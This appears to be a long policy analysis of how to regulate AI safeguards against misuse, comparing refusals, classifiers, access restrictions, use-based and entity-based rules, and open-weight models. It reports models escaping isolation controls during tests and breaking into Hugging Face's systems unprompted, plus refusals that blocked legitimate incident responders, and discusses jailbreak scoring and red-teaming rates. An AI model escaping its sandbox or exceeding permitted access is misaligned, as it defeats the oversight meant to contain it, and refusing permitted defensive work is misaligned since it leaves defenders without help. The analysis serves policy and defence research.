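Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attack must get past an input classifier, the model's refusals and an output classifier, and that each layer stops 90% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of attacks get through. If the same attacks defeat all three, the second and third layers add nothing and 10% get through. Out of 10,000 attacks, 10 succeed in the first case and 1,000 in the second, even though each layer would get the same score in both cases when tested alone.

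A small overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose 1% of attacks use a disguise that defeats every layer, while the layers fail independently on the rest and each still stops 90% overall. About 1.07% of attacks then succeed, roughly ten times the rate if all failures were independent, and more than nine in ten of those successes use that disguise. The case for defence in depth therefore depends on the layers failing independently, which a developer has to demonstrate.

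The combined rate also affects how much monitoring can achieve. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 10%, seven attempts are enough. A developer that reviews accounts therefore has hundreds of chances to notice an attacker at the lower rate but very few at the higher one, although an attacker can spread attempts across many accounts.

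OpenAI describes its own layers similarly. In higher-risk cases, GPT-5.6's output classifiers can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the whole conversation, and flagged activity can lead to an account review. OpenAI also lists "differentiated access" as a layer. In a separate post on cybersecurity, OpenAI said it could not rely on any single category of safeguard, and gave "using vetted access alone" as one example.

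This reasoning gives even a neutral regulator some grounds for wanting different kinds of safeguard. Refusals and classifiers both depend on the content of a request, so the same disguised request may get past both. A permission check doesn't depend on wording, so an attacker has to steal a login or deceive the people who vet applicants. Adding a permission check may therefore reduce the risk more than adding another classifier, even if the two perform equally well in separate tests.

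### Comparison with other available tools

Anthropic's other main argument is that regulators should measure a model's risk against what people can already do without it. In a June 12 statement, the company said that Fable 5's safeguards made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". If a criminal can get the same help with a software flaw from another public product without a jailbreak, blocking that help in Fable 5 prevents little crime and takes a useful tool away from programmers who want to fix the flaw.

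Anthropic tested this on the reported jailbreak. According to its June 30 post, several weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic named could also produce such code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

Anthropic proposed including this comparison in a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would start with capability gain, meaning what a user can do with the jailbroken model that they could not do with other available tools. Scores would also depend on breadth (how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with), how much effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack, and how easily others could find the technique. A jailbreak that made Fable 5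 point out a well-known flaw in hospital software would score low on capability gain, because weaker models can do that. One that produced working exploits for unknown flaws in many hospital systems would score high on both capability gain and breadth.

This is more informative than counting jailbreaks, and it would let a regulator ignore trivial failures. But a comparison based on one set of outputs shows only that those outputs added little, not what else the same technique might elicit, so the scale also needs the measure of breadth.

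### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

Under a neutral rule, somebody must decide how much remaining risk is too much, and the two companies disagree on this. In its federal proposal, OpenAI says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. The proposal would eventually require pre-release evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests advanced models. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

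The company would thus still decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. When OpenAI concluded in September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, it was applying the standard in its own internal framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, notes that the internal framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Other companies' standards also differ. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, found many shared features but described each policy as a distinct approach to managing risk. Two developers could therefore pass their own tests with quite different amounts of risk remaining.

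OpenAI replies that the developer would be accountable for its decision. Under the proposal, the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response, and an independent auditor would check every year whether it was following its framework. The developer could still be liable for severe harm. These measures would make it harder to ignore a bad evaluation, but most would take effect after release, when a dangerous capability may already be in use.

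Anthropic would give the government more power. Although it objected to the June order, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as it used a fair and transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. This is closer to a true performance-based rule, because the government would set the required level of performance.

In the summer of 2026, the US government could block model releases but had not published the standard that safeguards had to meet. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer cannot show that its safeguards pass a test without knowing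 what the test is, so the companies' complaint seems fair on this point.

### When every developer can point to another

The argument from comparison has its own weakness, which is that the baseline can rise with each release. Each developer can say that its model adds little to what is already available, and the next developer can then use that model as the comparison. Suppose a regulator lets each new model give attackers up to 10% more help than the best tool already on the market. Eight successive releases at that limit would more than double the help available to attackers (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), even though every release passed. Nobody can measure this help so precisely, which makes the increase harder to notice.

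A developer can even use its own models as the comparison. Five of the eight models that Anthropic named as able to reproduce Fable 5's exploit code were its own. The comparison was relevant to whether the jailbreak had made matters worse that week, but it did not show that the earlier models had been safe to release.

Both companies reply that everyone should follow the same rules. Anthropic wants the government to write common standards into law and apply them equally to all developers of the most advanced models. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to work with other developers on shared standards "with or without government support". On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers be required to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before moving past successive capability thresholds. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026)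 called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but the word "sufficient" does leave open the main question of which safeguards are adequate.

Fixed thresholds offer some protection against drift. OpenAI classed Astra's cybersecurity abilities as "Critical" because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That definition does not loosen when a competitor's model can do the same, though OpenAI may still lower the required strength of the safeguards in response to a competitor.

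Common rules would remove much of the excuse, but regulators cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If such a model provides the same help, restricting a hosted one achieves less. A regulator could account for this by comparing a model only with tools it has no power to restrict. The comparison would include downloaded models but exclude competitors' hosted models and the developer's own previous hosted model.

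## The case for requiring restrictions on access

Under a neutral test, a developer could offer a very dangerous capability to the public as long as its refusals and filters performed well enough. Supporters of required access restrictions argue that, above some level of danger, no behavioural safeguard should be enough by itself. The developer should keep its refusals and also limit who can use the capability, however well those refusals perform.

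Some of the industry has moved toward restricting access. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for wider "Know Your Customer" measures, like the identity checks banks make on new clients, with stricter checks where the risk is higher.

### The same request from two people

The subject of a request reveals little about its purpose, as Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 show. Anthropic wrote that all security capabilities are dual use to some extent. Its classifiers are meant to let users take malware apart to see how it works but to block debugging it, although an analyst might do both to the same file in one afternoon. They also block techniques for avoiding detection, which Anthropic acknowledges defenders use regularly. The high-risk dual-use category includes penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and security assessments of industrial control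 systems, telephone networks and payment systems. These systems need testing, and a tester's requests can look exactly like a criminal's.

A company that argued strongly against the zero-jailbreak standard is blocking this work on Fable 5 until its access controls improve. In doing so, it accepts that its classifiers can't tell authorised testers from criminals.

That concession supports a narrower rule than the one supporters want. A developer that blocks all high-risk security work isn't relying on its classifiers to tell the two groups apart, and a regulator could accept the block if it worked. The identity argument alone implies only that a developer must check who someone is before providing this work to them. To show that a public model with a block is inadequate, supporters also have to argue that the block will sometimes fail and that society can't tolerate the failures.

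Checking identity also answers only the first part of Anthropic's question, which was who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A penetration tester's authority usually covers one client for a limited time, so a programme that vets applicants only when they join can't confirm it for each job. The developer could ask for proof of the client's consent every time, but this would slow work that is sometimes urgent.

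### What an auditor can inspect

A permission rule is written down, so an inspector can read it. The inspector can also obtain the list of approved accounts, compare it with the application files, and search the server's logs for any use of a restricted function by an unlisted account. Each mistake is a specific entry that the developer can correct. A classifier has no equivalent list of the requests it will wrongly allow, so an inspector mostly has to find its boundary by sending requests and seeing what happens.

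Sampling of this kind is a weak test for rare failures. If a tester sends *n* dangerous requests and the system blocks all of them, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 requests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million requests. Even then, the result would apply only to requests like those in the sample, and attackers look for different ones. The results can also become outdated when the system changes, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change in response to feedback.

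Auditors can check access restrictions only in part. They can verify that only approved accounts used a function, but whether the people behind those accounts deserved approval is a judgement, and nobody can audit a person's intentions. Restrictions also fail, for example when logins are stolen. Their advantage over refusals is that a failure usually leaves a record of the account involved, which an official without specialist skills can follow up. That matters for a body like the AI Office, which has few people able to attack a model's safeguards themselves.

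### When one success is too many

A filter that stops almost everything may still be inadequate if one success could kill thousands of people. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that developers, in their own reports, and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks would partly account for this risk by letting assessors raise a jailbreak's rating because of a single very severe output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

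Restricting access could reduce the number of harmful requests that get past a model's filters. Suppose malicious users make 100,000 attempts a year on a public model and its filters stop 99.99% of them, so ten succeed. If vetting kept out the people who make 99% of those attempts, only 1,000 a year would reach the same filters, and about one would succeed every ten years.

But developers often remove filters for vetted users, who applied in order to do restricted work. With no filters, all 1,000 remaining attempts could succeed, a hundred times as many as on the public model. Vetting alone would have to exclude 99.99% of malicious attempts to match the public filters. The malicious users who get through vetting may also be the most capable, such as a foreign intelligence service with a convincing front company. The argument from rare failures therefore supports using vetting together with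 filters, but not in place of them.

The strength of each argument depends on the field. In cybersecurity, the identity argument is strong because so much legitimate work looks like an attack, but victims can often repair the damage from a single exploit. In biology, one successful attack might start an epidemic, so rare failures matter far more. A regulator might therefore require restrictions in both fields, but for different reasons and at different thresholds.

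### From structured access to limits on agents

Developers were limiting access to models well before 2026. In 2019 OpenAI published an early language model, GPT-2, in stages and shared versions with partners, to give people time to assess each one. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, developed the general idea in 2022 under the name "structured access". He proposed that developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it remotely, so that they could prevent dangerous uses while preserving safe ones.

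Shevlane mainly contrasted structured access with publishing a model for anyone to download. His term covers limits on how people use a model as well as on who can use it, so Fable 5, which has filters but open sign-up, would qualify. People who now want users vetted before they can access dangerous functions are asking for something stricter.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, divided access into which part of a model a developer shares, what people may do with it, and which groups may do so. A university laboratory might be allowed to train a model further on the developer's servers but not to download it, while the public could only chat with it. They argued that access that is too loose could spread unprotected models that nobody can recall, while access that is too tight could delay safety research and concentrate power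 over AI. They also argued that experts lacked the data to choose well.

Companies were nonetheless making these choices, and *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) described them as often ad hoc and opaque. OpenAI's framework at the time, for instance, mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for deciding whom to trust. The paper proposed "Responsible Access Policies", in which a company would assess the risks of different groups of users and commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking access. These commitments would be voluntary, not legal conditions of release, although the paper suggested that governments later consider making good practice compulsory.

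AI agents carry out tasks by running software and making transactions, which raises the further question of what the model itself can access. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses. Because those means can be unexpected, they conclude that supervision after the fact no longer works for managing risk. They also point out that regulation normally assumes people can foresee and control the risks of their activities.

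This strengthens the case for technical limits on an agent's scope. A written policy requiring an agent to stay inside a client's network has the same weakness as a refusal, because it works only if the model complies. If the agent has no login for other systems and no network route to them, staying inside doesn't depend on its judgement. Verifying the user's identity wouldn't be enough either, since an honest user can set a lawful goal that the agent pursues by unlawful means.

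Technical limits can fail too. OpenAI reported that during internal security tests its models, running with reduced safeguards, got around controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. The incident is good evidence against trusting an agent to respect a boundary that isn't enforced. It is also evidence that enforced boundaries, like filters, need testing under attack.

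### Tying safeguards to hazard levels

If a rule applies "above some level of danger", someone has to define that level. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US proposal from November, would give this job to the government. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and the agencies would have six months to publish them.

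Under the proposal, independent federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards matched each model's risk and protected it from theft and misuse. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, the developer defines its own risk tiers and usually chooses its outside evaluators.

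The proposal doesn't say which safeguards each level would need, and it mentions neither refusals nor limits on users. The agencies could therefore decide that a strong refusal test was enough even at the highest level. But the two systems the proposal draws on suggest a different approach. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels require laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens to control who enters. The Department of Energy's hazard categories classify nuclear facilities by what an uncontrolled release of material could do, without taking safety systems into account.

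If the agencies copied that second feature, a model's hazard level would depend on what it could do with its refusals and filters switched off, so better refusals could never lower that level. This would clearly depart from the neutral test.

AI capabilities are harder to classify than nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh. A model's abilities can increase after release as people build better tools around it, and the danger of an ability can fall as other tools gain it too. Anthropic illustrates the second effect with Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have rated as severe on the company's scale, but one that led a model to find it today would rate zero, because every scanner already detects it. The agencies would have to revise the levels often, or developers would restrict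 harmless functions while newly dangerous ones stayed public.

### Who decides who gets in

If only trusted users may have a capability, whoever defines "trusted" gains power over everyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, asks who sets the access tiers, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" for people who are denied access. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, including vetting experts and controlling the setting in which they use a model. It objects that developers have set the terms of access case by case, and that the US executive order adds a classified threshold that outsiders can't examine.

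The June order on Fable 5, which barred foreign nationals, showed how quickly users in allied countries could lose a model. RUSI expects such decisions to push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones. Singapore's national programme, for example, already builds on Qwen, the open-weight model family from China's Alibaba. If many users follow, restrictions on American models will send some of them to models with weaker safeguards.

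RUSI notes that a company negotiating alone with a government has little power to refuse its terms. Companies may also misuse their discretion. Kembery and Reed point out that a developer may prefer whichever arrangement brings in more paying customers, even if it also helps malicious users.

These objections are strong against secret or improvised restrictions, but weaker against those with published criteria and a legal basis. RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the public EU statute that lets the AI Office demand access for its own evaluations. It argues that a shared standard would also help developers resist political pressure.

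Publishing criteria wouldn't help an applicant whom a developer had wrongly rejected. Kembery and Reed wanted companies to make their policies public so that governments and researchers could challenge them openly, but this wouldn't give the rejected applicant a right of appeal. A useful appeal would need written reasons, a short deadline and a decision-maker independent of the developer. It would be hardest to provide when the reasons came from classified intelligence, and abuse would also be hardest to detect in those cases.

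Filters, like access restrictions, give developers power over who can use a model's capabilities. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's broad block on biology queries shut out biologists regardless of their qualifications. An access programme would at least let them apply for access.

### Defenders without the best tools

Large banks and security firms can pass vetting more easily than a small hospital with two IT staff, or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software. Yet attackers can exploit flaws in the volunteer's code wherever other organisations use it. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last, and defenders lose part of that period while they wait for approval.

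Keeping the best model from the public also doesn't stop attackers from using AI. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. The group built its own software around a commercially available model. Defenders without the strongest tools may therefore still face capable, AI-assisted attackers.

Supporters can reply that restrictions can have several tiers instead of admitting a few insiders and excluding everyone else. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 already suggest a lowest tier. The company aims to let the public use the model to find flaws that other widely available models can find, although its safety margin still blocks a large share of such requests. It reserves its firmer blocks for finding flaws that other models would miss and for writing exploits automatically. A middle tier could let people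 who pass a quick identity check test systems they have proved they control. Only organisations that had passed detailed vetting would get the fullest access. Kembery and colleagues add that governments should consider how to help people who lose access or are made worse off by these choices, which could include paying for security work on behalf of the volunteer or the small hospital.

Graded tiers reduce the burden on defenders but don't remove it, because a check quick enough for a volunteer is also easier for a criminal to pass. A regulator could reduce the remaining burden by making each restriction expire unless the developer showed that the restricted function still gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. A volunteer has much less reason to object to a three-month wait for a tool than to a restriction that may never end.

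## The case for regulating developers or uses instead

The debate over refusals and access restrictions rests on the assumption that the law should focus on how developers keep dangerous help from the wrong people. Some critics think it should focus elsewhere. Advocates of use-based regulation want to punish harmful conduct and regulate the products in which people use AI, such as medical software. Advocates of entity-based regulation want officials to supervise the largest developers as organisations, much as they supervise banks. Defenders of open-weight models object that refusals and access rules both stop working once anyone can download the model. These critics often oppose the same bills, but they would write very different laws. A purely use-based law would leave model developers almost unregulated, while an entity-based one could put inspectors in their offices.

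### What a model cannot see

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) made an early case for regulating uses, under the heading "Regulate usage, not development". Nobody can build a computer or a pen that cannot be used for blackmail, and the law punishes the blackmailer rather than the pen maker. Howard argued that a general-purpose AI model is the same kind of tool because it only performs calculations until somebody connects it to something. Howard concluded that governments should hold users liable, secure sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories, and require people to disclose when they connect AI to those facilities.

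Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment, is usually an ordinary email about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page or the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. This kind of misuse requires no jailbreak, so a model could pass every refusal test and still help the criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous links, which work no matter who or what wrote the message.

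They made an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and supported training models to refuse it. They also thought reviewing accounts was much easier than judging single requests, since a reviewer can look at hundreds of requests together and sometimes at the resulting attack. They wanted everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. So even this essay, which critics of model regulation often draw on, supports some duties for developers.

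The email example suits the argument unusually well. An exploit for hospital software is closer to a finished tool than an email is, so refusing to write one withholds something from a criminal, though also from an authorised tester. The essay's biology example is less convincing now than it was in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out then that the dangerous information was already online and that the hard part was laboratory work, where a terrorist's questions would look like anyone else's. To be sure of not helping, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They presented this as a restriction nobody would accept, but Anthropic came close to it when it blocked biology queries in Fable 5.

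Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Later events favour this view. The point about context is still correct, but it matters less as the help a model can give on its own becomes more dangerous, because a developer then has more reason to accept crude blocking.

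### Punishment after a catastrophe

Liability works fairly well for fraud because frauds are frequent, the police catch some of the people who commit them, and money can repair much of the damage. None of this is true of an engineered epidemic. The attacker may expect to die or may have a government's protection, and a court can't compensate the thousands of people killed.

Suing the developer has a different limit. An attack might cause $20 billion of damage, with a 10% chance that investigators can trace it to a particular model, whose developer has $5 billion in assets. The developer's expected payment would then be at most 10% of $5 billion, or $500 million, which is 2.5% of the damage. Raising the penalty would not increase that maximum, because the developer cannot pay more than it has.

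Even a 10% chance of tracing the model may be too high an estimate. When OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, staff at Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and could reconstruct what the intruder did. Yet Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company still didn't know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI later provided that information, but a criminal would have had no reason to do so.

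Supporters of use-based rules can reasonably reply that their approach can act before an attack. Howard's proposal to secure laboratories is preventive, as is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that the US AI Action Plan already requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen. Such measures hinder attackers whichever model they use, and even if they use none.

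But these defences take time and money. Howard acknowledged that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but argued that it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. That is a fair argument against policing computing hardware, but not against refusals or customer checks on a hosted model, which affect nobody's computer. Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that defences outside the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society". Until hospitals and DNA suppliers have these defences in place, the model's own safeguards have to provide some of the missing protection.

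### When only the application company has duties

Use-based regulation also covers companies that build products on someone else's model, such as a software firm that adapts a general model to summarise doctors' notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that putting the duty on such a firm can leave the product less safe than no regulation at all. The argument for putting it there is that the firm knows its users better than the model's developer does.

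In their analysis, the developer invests in safety first, the application company then adds to it, and the two share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. A small example with their simplest formulas shows what can go wrong. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds 1 unit, because any more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The product's safety is 2, and each firm earns 4 − 1 = 3.

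Now the regulator requires only the application company to deliver a product with safety of at least 1.8. The developer can contribute nothing to safety, because the application company must make up the whole amount. The application company spends 1.8² = 3.24 to earn 3.6, so it still comes out slightly ahead. The developer earns 3.6 instead of 3, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

Regulating both firms can work better. If the developer must add at least 1.2 units of safety and the finished product must reach 2.4, each firm adds 1.2 and earns 4.8 − 1.44 = 3.36. Safety and both firms' profits rise because each firm can rely on the other's contribution.

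The backfiring result applies to weak rules, those set at or below the level firms would have reached anyway. Laufer stressed in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the analysis describes an incentive and doesn't measure any existing law. The analysis also assumes that customers pay more for safer products. This is doubtful for misuse, because a hospital hit by ransomware was probably never a customer of the model the attacker used. But if customers don't pay for protection against misuse, developers have even less reason to provide it, which makes an application-only rule look worse. The problem largely disappears where one company makes both the model and the product, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their chatbots.

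Use-based rules can also be more burdensome than their supporters expect. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, examined a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in important decisions such as hiring. They argued that the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media. The employer would also have had little ability to find dangerous tendencies the AI model had acquired in training.

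### Supervising the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies, whatever they release. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI models. They compare this with how US regulators treat banks and insurers, whose products change quickly and can suddenly become risky if the firm's processes fail. Drug regulators instead approve individual products, but a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

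The proposal is meant to avoid a practical difficulty with regulating individual models. Thresholds based on training computation, like those in the EU and California, can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Developers also constantly modify and combine models, which makes it hard to define when a model is new enough to need fresh tests. A company's annual spending changes more slowly and is easier for officials to check.

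In place of a refusal rate, an entity regulator would examine how the company finds and handles danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without endorsing any particular set:

- regular disclosure of newly discovered capabilities and dangerous tendencies, and of the tests and precautions the company used
- controls on employees who might sabotage systems or steal secrets, and on powerful models that the company uses internally
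- a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent auditors for the riskiest decisions
- at the strictest end, licences and continuous inspection like those for nuclear power plants.

An entity regulator reviewing Astra's refusal rate, for example, would ask who decided that the rate was high enough, whether they could have delayed the release, and whether anyone would notice if the rate fell after an update. The regulator could draw on outside assessments of a company's safety and security practices, which are the subject of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

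The Hugging Face break-in strongly supports this approach. No customer was involved, so neither a refusal score nor a check on customers would have revealed the danger. An inspector who examined how OpenAI isolated its tests might have found it.

Ball has since gained a stake in the subject. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he was joining the company to lead a team that would shape its policy on advanced AI and its internal governance. The 2025 proposal would still burden companies like OpenAI and spare small ones.

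California's law already mixes the two approaches, because it defines advanced models and their developers separately, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies.

### The question an entity regulator still has to answer

Choosing which companies to regulate doesn't settle what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that an entity-based system "will need to address many of the same issues" as a model-based one. A developer could have a capable risk officer, honest reports and respected auditors, and still decide to offer exploit writing to the public with only refusals and filters as safeguards. If the regulator accepts that decision because the process was sound, it is treating a good process as enough to make refusals adequate. To overrule the decision, it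 would need a standard for safeguards, so it would still have to decide whether refusals are adequate.

The best reply is that a regulator that can't measure safety directly can learn a good deal from a company's process. A refusal rate is stronger evidence if the testers were free to report failures and the company had time to fix them. Supervision also continues between releases, when the results of a single test would be going out of date. Entity regulation therefore helps regulators judge evidence about safeguards, but it can't replace that judgement. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and GovAI, similarly call entity regulation a foundation for other measures. They warn that it can turn into "formalistic compliance" and that licensing can favour established firms.

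Smaller developers are a harder problem. Goemans and colleagues report that a small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family matched o3-mini, a larger OpenAI model, by using a technique that spends more computation on each answer. If dangerous abilities spread this way, a company could provide them while spending far less than $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that supervising the largest firms would then not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which supporters of use-based regulation also want.

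### Models that anyone can download

In July 2026, more than 230 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure whose flaws outsiders can't detect. They also accepted that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the parameters.

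That concession leads to a broader argument against both kinds of safeguard. A determined attacker can switch to a downloaded model, where neither kind works, while the blocks and application forms on hosted services mostly affect law-abiding users.

Security professionals have made this complaint most forcefully. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) describes analysts whose models refuse to explain a piece of malware during an attack, so they have to analyse it by hand. Attackers, Bianco writes, can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Telling the model that the work is authorised may not help. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied requests from a student cyber-defence competition in *Defensive Refusal Bias* and found that models from 2024 refused more often when the students said they had authorisation.

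Hugging Face ran into the problem during the July break-in. Its staff tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial AI models, but the models blocked the requests because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reported that this part of the disclosure received more attention than the attack.

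This is good evidence against relying on refusals and filters alone, but weaker evidence against restricting access, since a trusted access programme could have served these responders. The programme would have helped only if they had joined beforehand, because responders would not want to apply during a break-in. It also would not have kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within Hugging Face's own systems, which was the other benefit the company mentioned. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

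How much an attacker loses by switching from a hosted model to an open-weight one depends on how much more capable the hosted model is. Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, blocking a hosted model achieves little against a skilled attacker where reasoning is what matters. But when a hosted model is well ahead, blocking it denies attackers the extra capability until other models catch up, which gives defenders time to repair their systems. Less skilled attackers may also struggle to switch. Bianco notes that most organisations lack the expertise to change models at short notice. Many criminals presumably lack it too, although they can choose when to attack and so may have more time to switch.

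Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter in a statement published by Anthropic. He opposed banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. But he disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

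Amodei proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, and acknowledged that this would eventually need China's participation. For an open-weight model, such a test would have to measure what the model can do without its refusals. If those abilities are too dangerous, better refusals won't solve the problem. The developer would have to remove the abilities in a lasting way or not publish the model.

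Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web publishing project Drupal, supports open weights but accepts that release may be the last moment anyone has control. In *Responsibility follows control*, he proposes making each participant responsible for what it controls: developers for testing and release, product builders for what the system can reach, and users for deliberate misuse. He would let governments block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed that line, but he expected one to.

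The second condition could be very hard to meet if a developer in another country is likely to publish a similar model within months. A regulator could still meet it by counting a delay as a reduction in danger, as long as somebody uses the delay to fix hospital software or expand DNA screening.

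## How well refusals and filters hold up

Every position on regulating safeguards depends partly on how hard it is to get a forbidden answer out of a model. The main way to measure this is red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. Testers have broken some systems in minutes, while others have held up almost completely through more than a thousand hours of attack. Much of the difference comes from who attacked, what help the developer gave them and what they counted as success, so the number of hours is hard to interpret without those details.

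### Refusals without filters

Developers often test refusals with the filters switched off, to see what the model does by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes one such test. OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, then counted how often each of its models refused to give unsafe help. Astra refused 91.5% of the time in the cybersecurity part of the test, a figure OpenAI announced before the model's release.

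| Jailbreak prompts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's very poor scores don't show how it handles ordinary dangerous requests, because OpenAI built the prompts to defeat its earlier models. The same choice of prompts makes Astra look better, because OpenAI trained it to resist attacks of this kind and none of the prompts were chosen for having worked on it. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that wasn't used in that training, which makes Astra's result more convincing, but a new set built from its own failures could make it look much weaker. OpenAI thinks some of Luna's scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate.

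OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which automated attackers conversed with the model and adapted to its answers. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in a set number of attempts. This test is closer to what a persistent user would do, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

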